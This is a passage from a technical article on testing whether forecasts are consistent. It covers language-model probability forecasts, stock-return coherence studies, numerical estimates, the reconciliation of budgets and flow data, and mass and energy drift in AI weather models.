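| Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrases get equal answers | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
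| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
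| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | – | – |

The two rules about conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations with accuracy on both sets of questions. For negation, the simplest check, the correlations had opposite signs on the two sets. One possible reason is that a forecaster can pass some checks by not committing itself. Answering 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including negation. It fails the two conditional rules, because 0.5 × 0.5 doesn't equal 0.5, and the rule that splits "A or B" into two exclusive parts, because 0.5 + 0.5 doesn't equal 0.5. These three checks had the highest correlations on the news questions. The pattern is less clear on questions from the forecasting sites, where the third rule's correlation was only 0.20.

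The pool of forecasters was too small for fine distinctions, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. With a dozen forecasters and no real relationship between the two scores, the correlation would still be above 0.58 or below −0.58 about one time in 20. The −0.36 for negation could easily be due to chance, and so could many of the weaker positive correlations. The 0.92 for the conditional check is the highest of ten, so it probably overstates the relationship, although the 0.71 on separate questions suggests that the relationship is real. Differences in training data may also have obscured the results, because a strong model whose data ended early has less information about recent events and can have a worse Brier score than a weaker one.

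The researchers also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and found correlations of 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined market metric's correlations were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, while the frequentist metric's were much higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. How much better a constraint check predicts forecasting accuracy than an ordinary exam does therefore depends on how testers score the violations.

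### Fifteen models and the next day's stock return

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published a comparison based on questions whose logical links are certain. They chose two stocks for each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, a model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, but not the stock's name. It answered 14 questions about four ranges for the next day's return, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. It answered each question in a separate session.

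They tested 15 models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from August 2025, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. Since the profit is a lower bound on the largest error, the largest error among Mistral's 14 probabilities averaged at least about 20 percentage points.

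Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, but ranking the models by Brier score and by arbitrage profit gave very similar results, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Arbitrage profit, the measure of coherence, differed by more than sampling error could explain in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for the Brier score.

The Brier scores are close together because nobody can predict much about tomorrow's return. If scaled returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would still average about 0.205 on these questions. Most of every model's score therefore comes from the market's uncertainty, and the differences in skill are small by comparison. Arbitrage profit doesn't have this noise because it doesn't use the outcomes. But separating models reliably isn't evidence that it measures accuracy, since the average length of their answers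 might separate most pairs too. The evidence that coherence is related to accuracy is the rank correlation, which depends on the same noisy Brier scores.

Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, because incoherence is itself a kind of error. Predd and colleagues proved that moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent ones reduces the total squared error whatever the outcome. For Mistral, the reduction in the Brier score would have been at least 0.2² / 14, or about 0.003, which is a noticeable share of the 0.019 difference between the best and worst models.

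Some models' training data may have included the returns, since the data extend beyond the test period. A model that had memorized an outcome would be both accurate and coherent, which would inflate the correlation. There is little sign of memorization, though, because even the best Brier score is close to that of an ideal forecaster with no memory of the outcomes. GPT-OSS-120B was released before the first test date, so its training data could not have included the returns.

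### How the same model becomes more or less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for most of their other experiments. When they showed it the returns of two stocks together, its answers became less coherent even on questions about a single stock. Adding 16 questions about both stocks, such as whether each would fall by more than one standard deviation, raised the average profit by a further 0.0024, which is more than its profit in the original test.

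Adding questions cannot lower the profit, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Every set had eight questions, four about the ranges for stock A and four about combinations of A and B. In a "linked" set, the combinations split one of A's ranges into its four possible cases for B, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In a "dispersed" set, each combination belonged to a different range of A, so this constraint did not apply. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets. In a similar experiment with two days instead of two stocks, it was 0.0021 higher. With the number of questions held fixed, the model's forecasts were therefore less coherent when more relations connected them.

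Relevant information made the model more coherent in some cases and less coherent in others. Telling it how many of the 60 returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent. Telling it to count them itself, use the proportions as a starting point and then apply its judgement made it much less coherent, perhaps because it applied that judgement differently in each session. Naming the company made it slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline made it much less coherent.

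Irrelevant remarks could increase incoherence about tenfold. The researchers added one of seven notes from an imaginary user, and at least six led to significantly higher profits. The notes with the largest effects expressed a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and optimism about the stock. Even a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning had an effect. A user's optimism might conceivably be a reason to expect a rise, but it should then change all 14 answers coherently.

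Asking about an event and its complement in the same query made the model more coherent, while pairing less closely related events made it less coherent. The model could evidently produce a consistent set of probabilities, since it was almost fully coherent when it saw all 14 questions at once.

These experiments make it harder to rank models by coherence. A remark about coffee changes a model's coherence score even though it adds no information about stocks. Andrews and Sarkar didn't test whether a different prompt would change the order of the 15 models.

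They also asked about the first trading day after 2, 5 and 10 years, dates that no one can check yet. The question was still about a single day's return, not the total return over the period, and it assumed that the stock would still be listed. Average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, more than three times the figure for the next day but no higher at ten years than at two. No one can check until 2035 whether the more coherent ten-year forecasts are also more accurate.

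### Agents scored on plausibility

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, applied a broader idea of consistency to more varied questions. *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (FutureSearch, 2026) compared nine agents, each a language model that researches a question for several minutes before answering. The agents answered 1,430 yes-or-no questions about events in May and June. The outcomes were already known, but the agents could search only a copy of the web saved before those outcomes occurred.

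Even with that many questions, Brier scores separated only 22 of the 36 pairs of agents, and four of the agents just behind the leader scored within 0.004 of each other. The number of questions needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so telling apart two agents whose scores are half as far apart takes four times as many questions. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament for human forecasters, resolved only about 500 questions in four years.

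FutureSearch's consistency score also covers forecasts that obey the laws of probability but are implausible together. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are coherent, because the second event implies the first and is less likely. But they also imply that if Russia invades such a country, there is at least a seven-in-eight chance that Austria will be a target, which is absurd. A reviewing model looks for such combinations and revises the forecasts, in this case by raising the first slightly and cutting the second sharply. The score is the average size of the revision per question, in percentage points.

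The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, 0.96 points per question, and was the most accurate. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The consistency score separated 26 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score.

Much of that correlation comes from the first and last agents, which both rankings placed identically. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.85 among nine agents to about 0.68 among seven, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The nine agents also include several versions of the same underlying models, so they provide less independent evidence than nine different models would. FutureSearch cautions that Opus 5's training data extend to May 2026, closer to the test questions than any other agent's.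 The company looked for signs that the model had memorized outcomes and found none.

A bigger difficulty is that the score depends on the reviewer's own judgement. The reviewer has to know something about Austria to judge an invasion of it unlikely, because no rule of probability implies that. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents that disagree with it will tend to be less accurate, whether or not they contradict themselves. The score may therefore partly measure how far an agent's forecasts are from those of a well-informed reviewer. That could be very useful, but it isn't a test of consistency alone. FutureSearch is also assessing a method that it developed and uses. It reports that the reviewer's revisions improved accuracy on average for all nine agents, which would be expected whether the reviewer was correcting inconsistencies or applying its own knowledge of the events.

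FutureSearch turned to plausibility because it believes that leading agents rarely fail purely logical checks, but this may not be true of all capable systems. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, and added linked questions written by another language model. The root-mean-square violation was about 22 percentage points for an event and its negation and 47 points for partitions into three or more outcomes. Some of this could come from badly written linked questions, though the researchers checked them.

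### Are stronger models simply better at both?

If stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, consistency and accuracy will correlate even if they have no direct connection. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. If it explained all of it, a tester could rank forecasters by any general test of ability and skip the constraint checks.

More capable models tend to forecast better. In *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that keeps adding new questions about the future, models trained with more computing power had lower (better) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.67. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.68 across 23 models between accuracy on the same benchmark and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of ability. The correlation was weaker, at 0.48, for questions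 about how a simulated strategy game would unfold, where no model could have read about the outcome.

Almost any two tests of language models rank the models in a fairly similar order. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that the correlations are higher when the models span a long period, because a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on nearly every test. The correlations of 0.85 and 0.91 between consistency and accuracy should therefore be compared with about 0.7 rather than zero.

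A rough calculation suggests that general ability doesn't fully explain the correlation between consistency and accuracy. If ability were the only link, that correlation would be about the product of their separate correlations with ability. Using 0.68 for accuracy and Epoch AI's median of 0.73 for consistency, the product is about 0.5, and it would be only 0.68 even if consistency followed ability perfectly. Andrews and Sarkar's correlation of 0.91 is higher than that, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.97 for 15 models. FutureSearch's 0.85 is less informative because the interval for nine agents is about 0.4 to 0.97. These intervals treat the models as independent, which related models aren't, and the correlations with ability come from other models and questions.

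The stock test also counts against the simple version of the objection, because its most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, was older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the researchers used each provider's default reasoning settings, so some models may have used more reasoning per answer than others.

The correlation could still come from a narrower ability that helps with both coherence and accuracy, such as careful counting. In the stock test, a model that correctly counts how many of the 60 returns fall in each range, and answers with those proportions, will be coherent and about as accurate as anyone can expect, while a model that guesses each answer separately will be neither. GPT-OSS-120B did become more coherent when the researchers supplied the counts. If counting explains both coherence and accuracy, the 0.91 correlation may not apply to questions about elections or wars, where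 a forecaster must find the evidence and interpret it. Paleka and colleagues' questions were closer to that kind, and their combined correlations were lower.

Comparing one model before and after it is trained to forecast better avoids comparing models of different sizes and ages. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They rewarded it for correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not for consistency. They then gave it Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028.

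The model became more consistent after it was trained on outcomes, but it isn't clear by how much. The main text reports improvements of 44% on the market metric and 19% on the frequentist one, while an appendix gives 15% and 4% overall and a worse result for negation. Even the smaller figures would mean that learning from outcomes made the model slightly more consistent as a side effect. Better forecasting may not account for all of the gain, because the training also improved the model's calibration on tests of general knowledge and science.

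Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to satisfy particular rules, accuracy didn't reliably improve. Yuan and colleagues had a language model with no special training for the task remove contradictions from GPT-5.1's forecasts. It removed all the contradictions they measured, but the Brier score became 4% worse. A ranking by consistency is therefore easiest to trust when nobody has optimised the forecasters for it. Paleka and colleagues themselves point out that once developers train models to pass the checks, a high score may reflect that training more than the quality of the forecasts.

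## Numerical estimates: ranges, orderings and totals

People also ask models for quantities such as costs, populations and dates. These have no common scale, so a tester has to work out which rules apply from what each number measures. Some rules always hold, such as that part of a population can't outnumber the whole. Others only usually hold, so an estimate that breaks one may still be correct.

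### Ranges and units

Suppose a model estimates that households in a city of one million people use 1.5 million cubic metres of water a day. Few readers would know whether that is plausible. Dividing by the population gives 1,500 litres per person, about ten times what a typical European uses at home. A range check often works better on a derived figure like this one, because people have a better idea of its normal range. That range comes from experience, so an estimate outside it needs an explanation but may still be right. A limit that comes from a definition is strict. For example, the number of homes with a water meter can't exceed the number of homes.

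A tester can also ask for the same quantity in two units. If a model estimates a distance as 300 kilometres in one session and 250 miles in another, the answers conflict, because 250 miles is about 402 kilometres.

Misplaced powers of ten are a particular risk in Fermi estimates, rough calculations that multiply a chain of guessed factors. The prompt in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) included an instruction to give every factor a unit and a warning that dropping or adding a factor of ten is the most common failure, though that warning was not a measured result.

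Because the factors multiply, a tester compares logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If the model also estimates water use at 150 litres per person, the product of its population and per-person figures differs from its total by a factor of ten. By the earlier lower bound on error, at least one of the three figures is off by a factor of at least 2.15, the cube root of ten. If the population is known, one of the other two is off by at least 3.16, the square root of ten.

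### Orderings that hold without exception

A 30% chance that a company will go bankrupt by the end of 2028 is inconsistent with a 25% chance that it will do so by the end of 2030, because every bankruptcy by the earlier date also counts by the later one. This rule applies only to questions about whether an event will happen by a given date. The chance that the company will be in bankruptcy proceedings on a particular day can fall from one year to the next, because companies also emerge from bankruptcy.

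Percentiles have a strict order too. The 90th percentile of a project's cost is a figure that the cost has a 90% chance of not exceeding. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) gives the general definition: for a level u between 0 and 1, the quantile is the smallest x for which

P(X ≤ x) ≥ u.

The median can't be above the 90th percentile. The median is the smallest x for which the chance of a result at or below x is at least 50%, and the 90th percentile is the smallest x for which that chance is at least 90%. Any x that meets the 90% condition also meets the 50% condition, so the smallest x for 50% can't be the larger of the two. They can be equal, though. If a raffle ticket has a 95% chance of paying nothing, its median payout and its 90th percentile payout are both zero.

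The definition also links percentiles to probabilities. If a model puts the 90th percentile of a cost at $5 million, it can give at most a 10% chance that the cost will exceed $5 million, so an estimate of 25% would be inconsistent. This check can catch percentiles that are in the right order but too close together to fit the model's stated probabilities.

Statistical models can produce percentiles that are out of order when they estimate each one separately, a fault known as quantile crossing. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) measured it in a neural network that predicts how long patients will survive and fits five levels one at a time. The paper's own models, which prevent crossing by design, had no crossings. *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) also found no crossings in its experiments, although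 its method can fail if percentiles cross.

Percentile crossing is easy to prevent. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) has its model predict the lowest percentile and then a series of increases, each passed through a function that can't return a negative number, so the percentiles are always in order.

Few studies seem to have checked whether the percentiles that language models write when asked are in the right order. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) instead uses a language model's internal state to estimate the spread of numbers the model would produce if sampled many times. It uses a separate output for each percentile, which doesn't guarantee that the percentiles will be in the right order.

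### Orderings that usually hold

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested five language models on a strict ordering and a looser one. The strict one was the conjunction rule, that "A and B" can't be more likely than A. For the looser one, they wrote "evidence ladders" of four steps, in which each step strengthens the evidence in one direction and the model's probability should move the same way. They call this a dose-response test. The table gives the error rates in English:

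| Model | Conjunction errors | Dose-response reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

The three models tested in all ten languages reversed between 26% and 47% of the steps. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that training after a model has learned to predict text fixes one-step rules more readily than reasoning across a sequence of evidence.

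The dose-response ordering, in which more study means a higher chance of passing, isn't a law of probability, so a forecast that violates it isn't necessarily showing a weakness. Suppose studying helps every student. Strong students pass 95% of the time after 10 hours and 98% after 30, while weak students pass 40% and 60% of the time. Strong students rarely need 30 hours, so they make up 80% of those who study for 10 hours and 10% of those who study for 30. The pass rate is then 84% for those who study for 10 hours and 64% for those who study for 30. A forecaster who knows only the hours should therefore give the student who studied longer a lower chance of passing.

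Such cases are probably a minority, and a good ladder rules them out by fixing everything else about the student. But the paper doesn't print any of its ladders, so readers can't judge how many of them do this. The 96 items form 24 ladders, with 72 pairs of neighbouring steps. If the expected direction were wrong in eight of the ladders, a model whose estimates always moved the right way would still score 24 reversals out of 72, or 33.3%. Noise could also produce such rates. If a step should raise the probability by 5 points and each answer varies with a standard deviation of 7 points, about 31% of single comparisons will go the wrong way. A reversal rate of 30% is therefore much weaker evidence of error than a conjunction rate of 10%, though the models may still have reasoned badly.

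A tester can make the evidence test strict by adding the opposite evidence. By the law of total probability, a start-up's chance of success must lie between its chance if the founder has run a company before and its chance if the founder hasn't, so a consistent model can't raise its estimate in both cases. Cho and Koshiyama ran a similar test by adding a favourable or an unfavourable sentence to their scenarios. Favourable sentences raised the estimates of two models by 13 to 15 points, and unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. But the sentences in one of their pairs aren't opposites, because a founder can have both ten years of industry experience and no start-up experience.

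OptimismBench's main score is less informative about optimism than its name suggests. For 60 everyday scenarios, the researchers asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. The score is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

in percentage points. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, which the paper calls optimistic, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored −5.1 and −7.7. But the formula is just the sum of the two answers minus 100. A model that answers 70% for success and 50% for failure scores +20, and so does one that answers 50% for success and 70% for failure. The paper's own opening example, 70% for success and 15% for failure, comes out as pessimistic.

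The scores show that 14 models gave the two outcomes too much total probability and two gave them too little. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge part of the problem when they split the score. GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 57% for success and 56% for failure, which they describe as inflating both answers rather than favouring success.

### Totals when every figure is uncertain

Sums need as much care as orderings, because some summaries of a quantity, such as medians, don't always add. Suppose two raffle tickets each have an independent 40% chance of paying $100. Each has a median payout of zero, but the chance that neither pays is only 36%, so the median of their total is $100. Averages do add, at $40 for each ticket and $80 for both. If a model's "best guess" is closer to a median than an average, its estimates of the parts can be consistent with its estimate of the total without summing to it.

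Suppose a model estimates averages and puts the two parts of a budget at 40 ± 4 and 35 ± 3 and the total at 90 ± 5, where each ± is one standard deviation. The parts add up to 75, which is 15 less than the estimated total. The standard deviations imply that each figure could be off by several units, so a tester needs to know whether the gap is larger than those uncertainties can explain.

If the errors are independent, their variances add. The gap has a variance of 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and a standard deviation of about 7.1, so a gap of 15 is 2.1 standard deviations. With normally distributed errors of the stated size, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. That suggests the stated errors are too small or the model made a mistake, but it isn't proof.

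Reconciliation then adjusts the figures until they agree, moving the least certain the most. Each one absorbs a share of the gap equal to its share of the variance:

- first part: 40 + 15 × 16/50 = 44.8
- second part: 35 + 15 × 9/50 = 37.7
- total: 90 − 15 × 25/50 = 82.5

*The Precision of National Income Estimates* (Stone, Champernowne and Meade, 1942) introduced this approach for national accounts, in which separate estimates of income and spending must agree. Chemical engineers also use it, because the mass entering each unit of a plant in a steady state must equal the mass leaving it, but flow meter readings never agree exactly.

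Forecasters face the same problem when they predict sales for every shop as well as for the whole company. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation* (2025) describes two simple solutions: adding up the forecasts for the parts (bottom-up), or dividing up the forecast for the total (top-down). Each ignores half of the information. In 2011, Rob Hyndman and colleagues proposed combining all the forecasts instead. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) explains their method as a projection, which moves the forecasts to a nearby set that adds up. A later version, minimum-trace reconciliation or MinT, weights the forecasts by how large their errors tend to be and how those errors vary together:

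reconciled forecasts = S(SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹ŷ.

Here ŷ lists the original forecasts, S is a matrix that adds the parts into totals, and W contains the variances and covariances of the forecast errors. For the budget, with independent errors, the formula gives the same result as the shares above. The other methods give different ones:

| Method | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 40 | 35 | 75 |
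| Top-down, in proportion to the parts | 48 | 42 | 90 |
| Equal weights | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Weighted by variance | 44.8 | 37.7 | 82.5 |

All four add up, so the constraint can't be used to choose between them. The argument for MinT is statistical. According to *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026), its inventors proved that it has the smallest mean squared error of any unbiased set of forecasts that adds up, and does at least as well as the original forecasts. The MinT formula adjusts the original forecasts linearly. It requires those forecasts to be right on average and W to be correct. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) calls estimating the error covariances in W a key challenge, especially for large hierarchies and forecasts far into the future.

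The first condition fails if one figure contains a plain mistake. If the true parts are 40 and 35 and the model misadded them, the adjustment corrects half of the error in the total but moves the two correct parts to 44.8 and 37.7. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) warns that a systematic fault in one industrial meter reading similarly biases the reconciled values. The calculated uncertainties do not reveal the mistake, because they shrink from 4, 3 and 5 to about 3.3, 2.7 and 3.5 whether the original gap was 1 or 50. A tester should therefore look for a faulty figure before making the adjustment.

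### Finding the faulty figure

A single balance is not enough to identify which figure is wrong. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, describe a test that divides each figure's adjustment by the adjustment's expected standard deviation. They show that a single total balance always gives every measurement the same score. In the budget, the adjustments are 4.8, 2.7 and 7.5, but each is 2.1 times its own standard deviation, so the largest adjustment does not indicate which figure is wrong.

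A second balance can indicate which figure is wrong. Suppose the model also divides the budget by region, into 41 ± 3 and 33 ± 4, which add up to 74 ± 5. The model has now given three estimates of the total, 75, 74 and 90, each with an uncertainty of ± 5. Comparing each one with the average of the other two gives differences of 1.1, 1.4 and 2.5 standard deviations. Tamhane and Mah's threshold, which allows for testing several figures at once, would be about 2.4 here. Only the stated total of 90 exceeds it, so that figure is suspect.

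Their own example, first published by Ripps in 1965, has two pipes entering a unit and two leaving it. Each carries a mixture of three chemicals in known proportions. The test can therefore use either one balance for the total flow or a separate balance for each chemical:

| Pipe | Measured flow | Adjusted flow | Score, total only | Score, three chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in) | 0.1858 | 0.1676 | 0.625 | 1.08 |
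| 2 (in) | 4.7935 | 4.8593 | 0.625 | 2.73 |
| 3 (out) | 1.2295 | 1.1730 | 0.625 | 2.62 |
| 4 (out) | 3.8800 | 3.8538 | 0.625 | 0.13 |

The total balance raises no concern. With three balances, the test statistics for pipes 2 and 3 exceed the threshold of 2.49. Each balance passes when tested alone because the apparent errors in the two pipes nearly cancel, but the three fail when tested together. Dropping either suspect meter makes the remaining readings consistent, so Tamhane and Mah leave the final decision to the engineer.

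In another of their examples, an ammonia plant, a range check showed which of two hydrogen meters to remove. The meters had identical scores, and removing either made the remaining readings fit equally well. But removing the second made the reconciled hydrogen flows in five pipes negative, which is impossible, while removing the first left every flow reasonable.

Extra balances don't always help. Bagajewicz's *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade* gives the example of a unit whose meters read 100 going in and 95 coming out. From these readings alone, you can't tell whether the first meter is reading 5 too high, the second is reading 5 too low, or the unit is leaking.

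Bagajewicz also describes a plant that recycles some of its material. A flow of 12 enters and joins the recycled material in pipe 2. The recycled material returns through pipe 4 and then pipe 5, so these two pipes must carry the same amount, and pipe 2 must carry 12 more. The meters on pipes 2, 4 and 5 read 18, 4 and 7. The true flows could be 18, 6 and 6, or 19, 7 and 7, or 16, 4 and 4. Each possibility requires two faulty meters, and no test of these readings can determine which is correct.

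### When the errors are shared

These tests depend on the assumed variances and on how the errors are correlated. In the budget, if the errors in the two parts have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both depend on the same guess about inflation, the standard deviation of the gap rises from 7.1 to 7.9, and the gap of 15 is 1.9 standard deviations. If the error in the total also has a correlation of 0.5 with the error in each part, much of the shared error cancels in the subtraction. The standard deviation then falls to 5.2, and the gap is 2.9 standard deviations.

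Correlated errors can also make the test point to the wrong figure. Suppose a model correctly puts the budget's total at 90 but leaves salaries out of both breakdowns, which sum to 75 and 74. The correct total then looks like the outlier. Comparing a total with two breakdowns locates the error only if the figures go wrong for different reasons, which is a strong assumption about answers from one language model. Asking a second model may not fix this, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that small models' errors on the same Fermi question tend to be shared.

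Engineers can estimate correlations from repeated readings of the same meters, and sales forecasters can estimate them from past errors, but a one-off estimate has no such history. National accountants have long had a similar problem. *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts* notes that most applied work has relied on subjective judgements of how reliable each figure is.

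One could ask the language model for its uncertainty. In the preprint *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five estimates and a weight for each. One question was how likely a keen birdwatcher was to drive a lorry for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925% and a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. When asked for a single number, it answered 2%.

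But asking for uncertainty can change the estimate. In a later experiment, Jhang compared prompts that asked for several candidate answers with and without weights. On problems with exact answers, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same candidates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so almost all of the increase came from asking for them. A tester who wants uncertainties for reconciliation may therefore do better to collect them in a separate session from the estimates.

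Few studies seem to have tested whether language models' estimates of the parts add up to their estimates of the whole, within the stated uncertainties. Methods for such a test have existed for decades, but how reliable they are with language models depends on how the errors in the estimates are correlated, which would have to be measured on questions with known answers.

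## AI weather models: mass, water and energy budgets

The total mass of dry air, which is everything in the atmosphere except water, barely changes over a few days, so it should be the same at the end of a weather forecast as at the start. Conventional weather models solve equations based on the conservation of mass and energy. Most AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead, and *WIND* (2026), which introduces one such model, notes that most of them don't enforce any conservation law. They typically predict the weather six hours ahead and then use that prediction as the input for the next six hours, so a small error in the total mass of air or water can grow over a ten-day forecast.

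### From surface pressure to a drift rate

Surface pressure is the weight of the air above one square metre of ground. Dividing it by the acceleration due to gravity, g, gives the mass of that air. For example, a pressure of 100,000 pascals (Pa), or 1,000 hectopascals (hPa), means 10,197 kilograms of air are above each square metre. If 25 of those kilograms are water vapour, the other 10,172 are dry air.

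Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, a preprint from June 2026, add up the dry air over the whole globe:

dry mass = sum over grid cells of A × (pₛ/g − w).

Here A is the area of a cell, pₛ is the surface pressure and w is the mass of water vapour above each square metre. To find w, they add up the specific humidity q, the fraction of the air's mass that is water vapour, from the top of the atmosphere to the ground:

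w = (1/g) ∫ q dp.

They then fit a straight line to the total over the forecast period and express its slope as a percentage of the starting mass:

drift rate = 100 × (slope in kilograms per day) / (mass at the start).

The drift rate for dry air should be zero, but a straight-line fit can miss a temporary error. If a model steadily lost air for five days and regained it at the same rate over the next five, the fitted slope would also be zero. To catch such errors, *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators* (2026) records the largest change from the starting value at any saved time.

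A check on dry air mass also depends on the pressure limits of the sum. In *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) added up the dry air between two fixed pressures, 1 hPa and 1,000 hPa. These fixed limits give every square metre the same total mass of air whatever the model predicts, so the calculated dry mass can change only when the water does. In FuXi, an AI model, the calculated dry mass fell for the first 72 hours and then rose until day 15. This shows that the forecast's total water rose and then fell, but not whether FuXi lost any air.

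### Why water and energy can change

Evaporation adds water to the atmosphere, and rain and snow remove it:

change in water = evaporation − precipitation.

Energy enters and leaves through the top of the atmosphere as radiation, and through the surface as radiation and heat:

change in energy = net energy in at the top − net energy out at the surface.

The total energy is

energy = (1/g) × sum over grid cells of A × ∫ (cₚT + Φₛ + Lq + ½(u² + v²)) dp.

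The first term, the heat capacity of air times its temperature, covers heat and the potential energy of air above the ground. Φₛ is the energy needed to lift a kilogram from sea level to ground level. Lq is latent heat, which water vapour releases when it condenses. The last term is the kinetic energy of the wind, where u is its eastward speed and v is its northward speed.

Kasteleyn and colleagues couldn't test these two balances because their forecasts came from WeatherBench 2, a public archive that doesn't have evaporation and precipitation for every model. Instead, they subtracted the trend over the same dates in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5.

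Only the dry-air check works without a reference answer, because the water and energy scores can't be calculated until ERA5 covers the forecast dates. These scores can also miss errors in the flows. A model that overpredicted both evaporation and rain by a millimetre a day could have a perfect water score, because the two errors cancel.

### Ten-day drift in four models

The team used one ten-day forecast from each of the 366 days of 2020 for five models. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi are purely data-driven. NeuralGCM combines neural networks with a physics solver, and HRES is ECMWF's physics-based forecast. The archive has no humidity data for FuXi, which leaves four models for the budgets. These are their drift rates over 240 hours, in percent per day:

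| Model | Dry air | Water, relative to ERA5 | Energy, relative to ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.1014 | −0.0101 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.2703 | −0.0175 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.1849 | −0.0023 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.0183 | +0.0029 |

The atmosphere contains about 5.13 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of dry air, so GraphCast loses about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, or 160 billion tonnes, a day. This lowers average surface pressure by about 3 Pa a day, or 31 Pa (0.31 hPa) over ten days. The ten-day drop is the same as the drop from climbing about two and a half metres.

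GraphCast loses roughly seven times as much dry air as it gains water, measured in kilograms. Its water drift is still 60 times larger as a percentage, because water makes up only about 0.25% of the atmosphere. If all the water vapour in the atmosphere fell as rain, it would form a layer about 25 millimetres deep. On that scale, GraphCast adds about 0.05 millimetres of water a day and Pangu-Weather removes about 0.07, while average global rainfall is about 3 millimetres a day.

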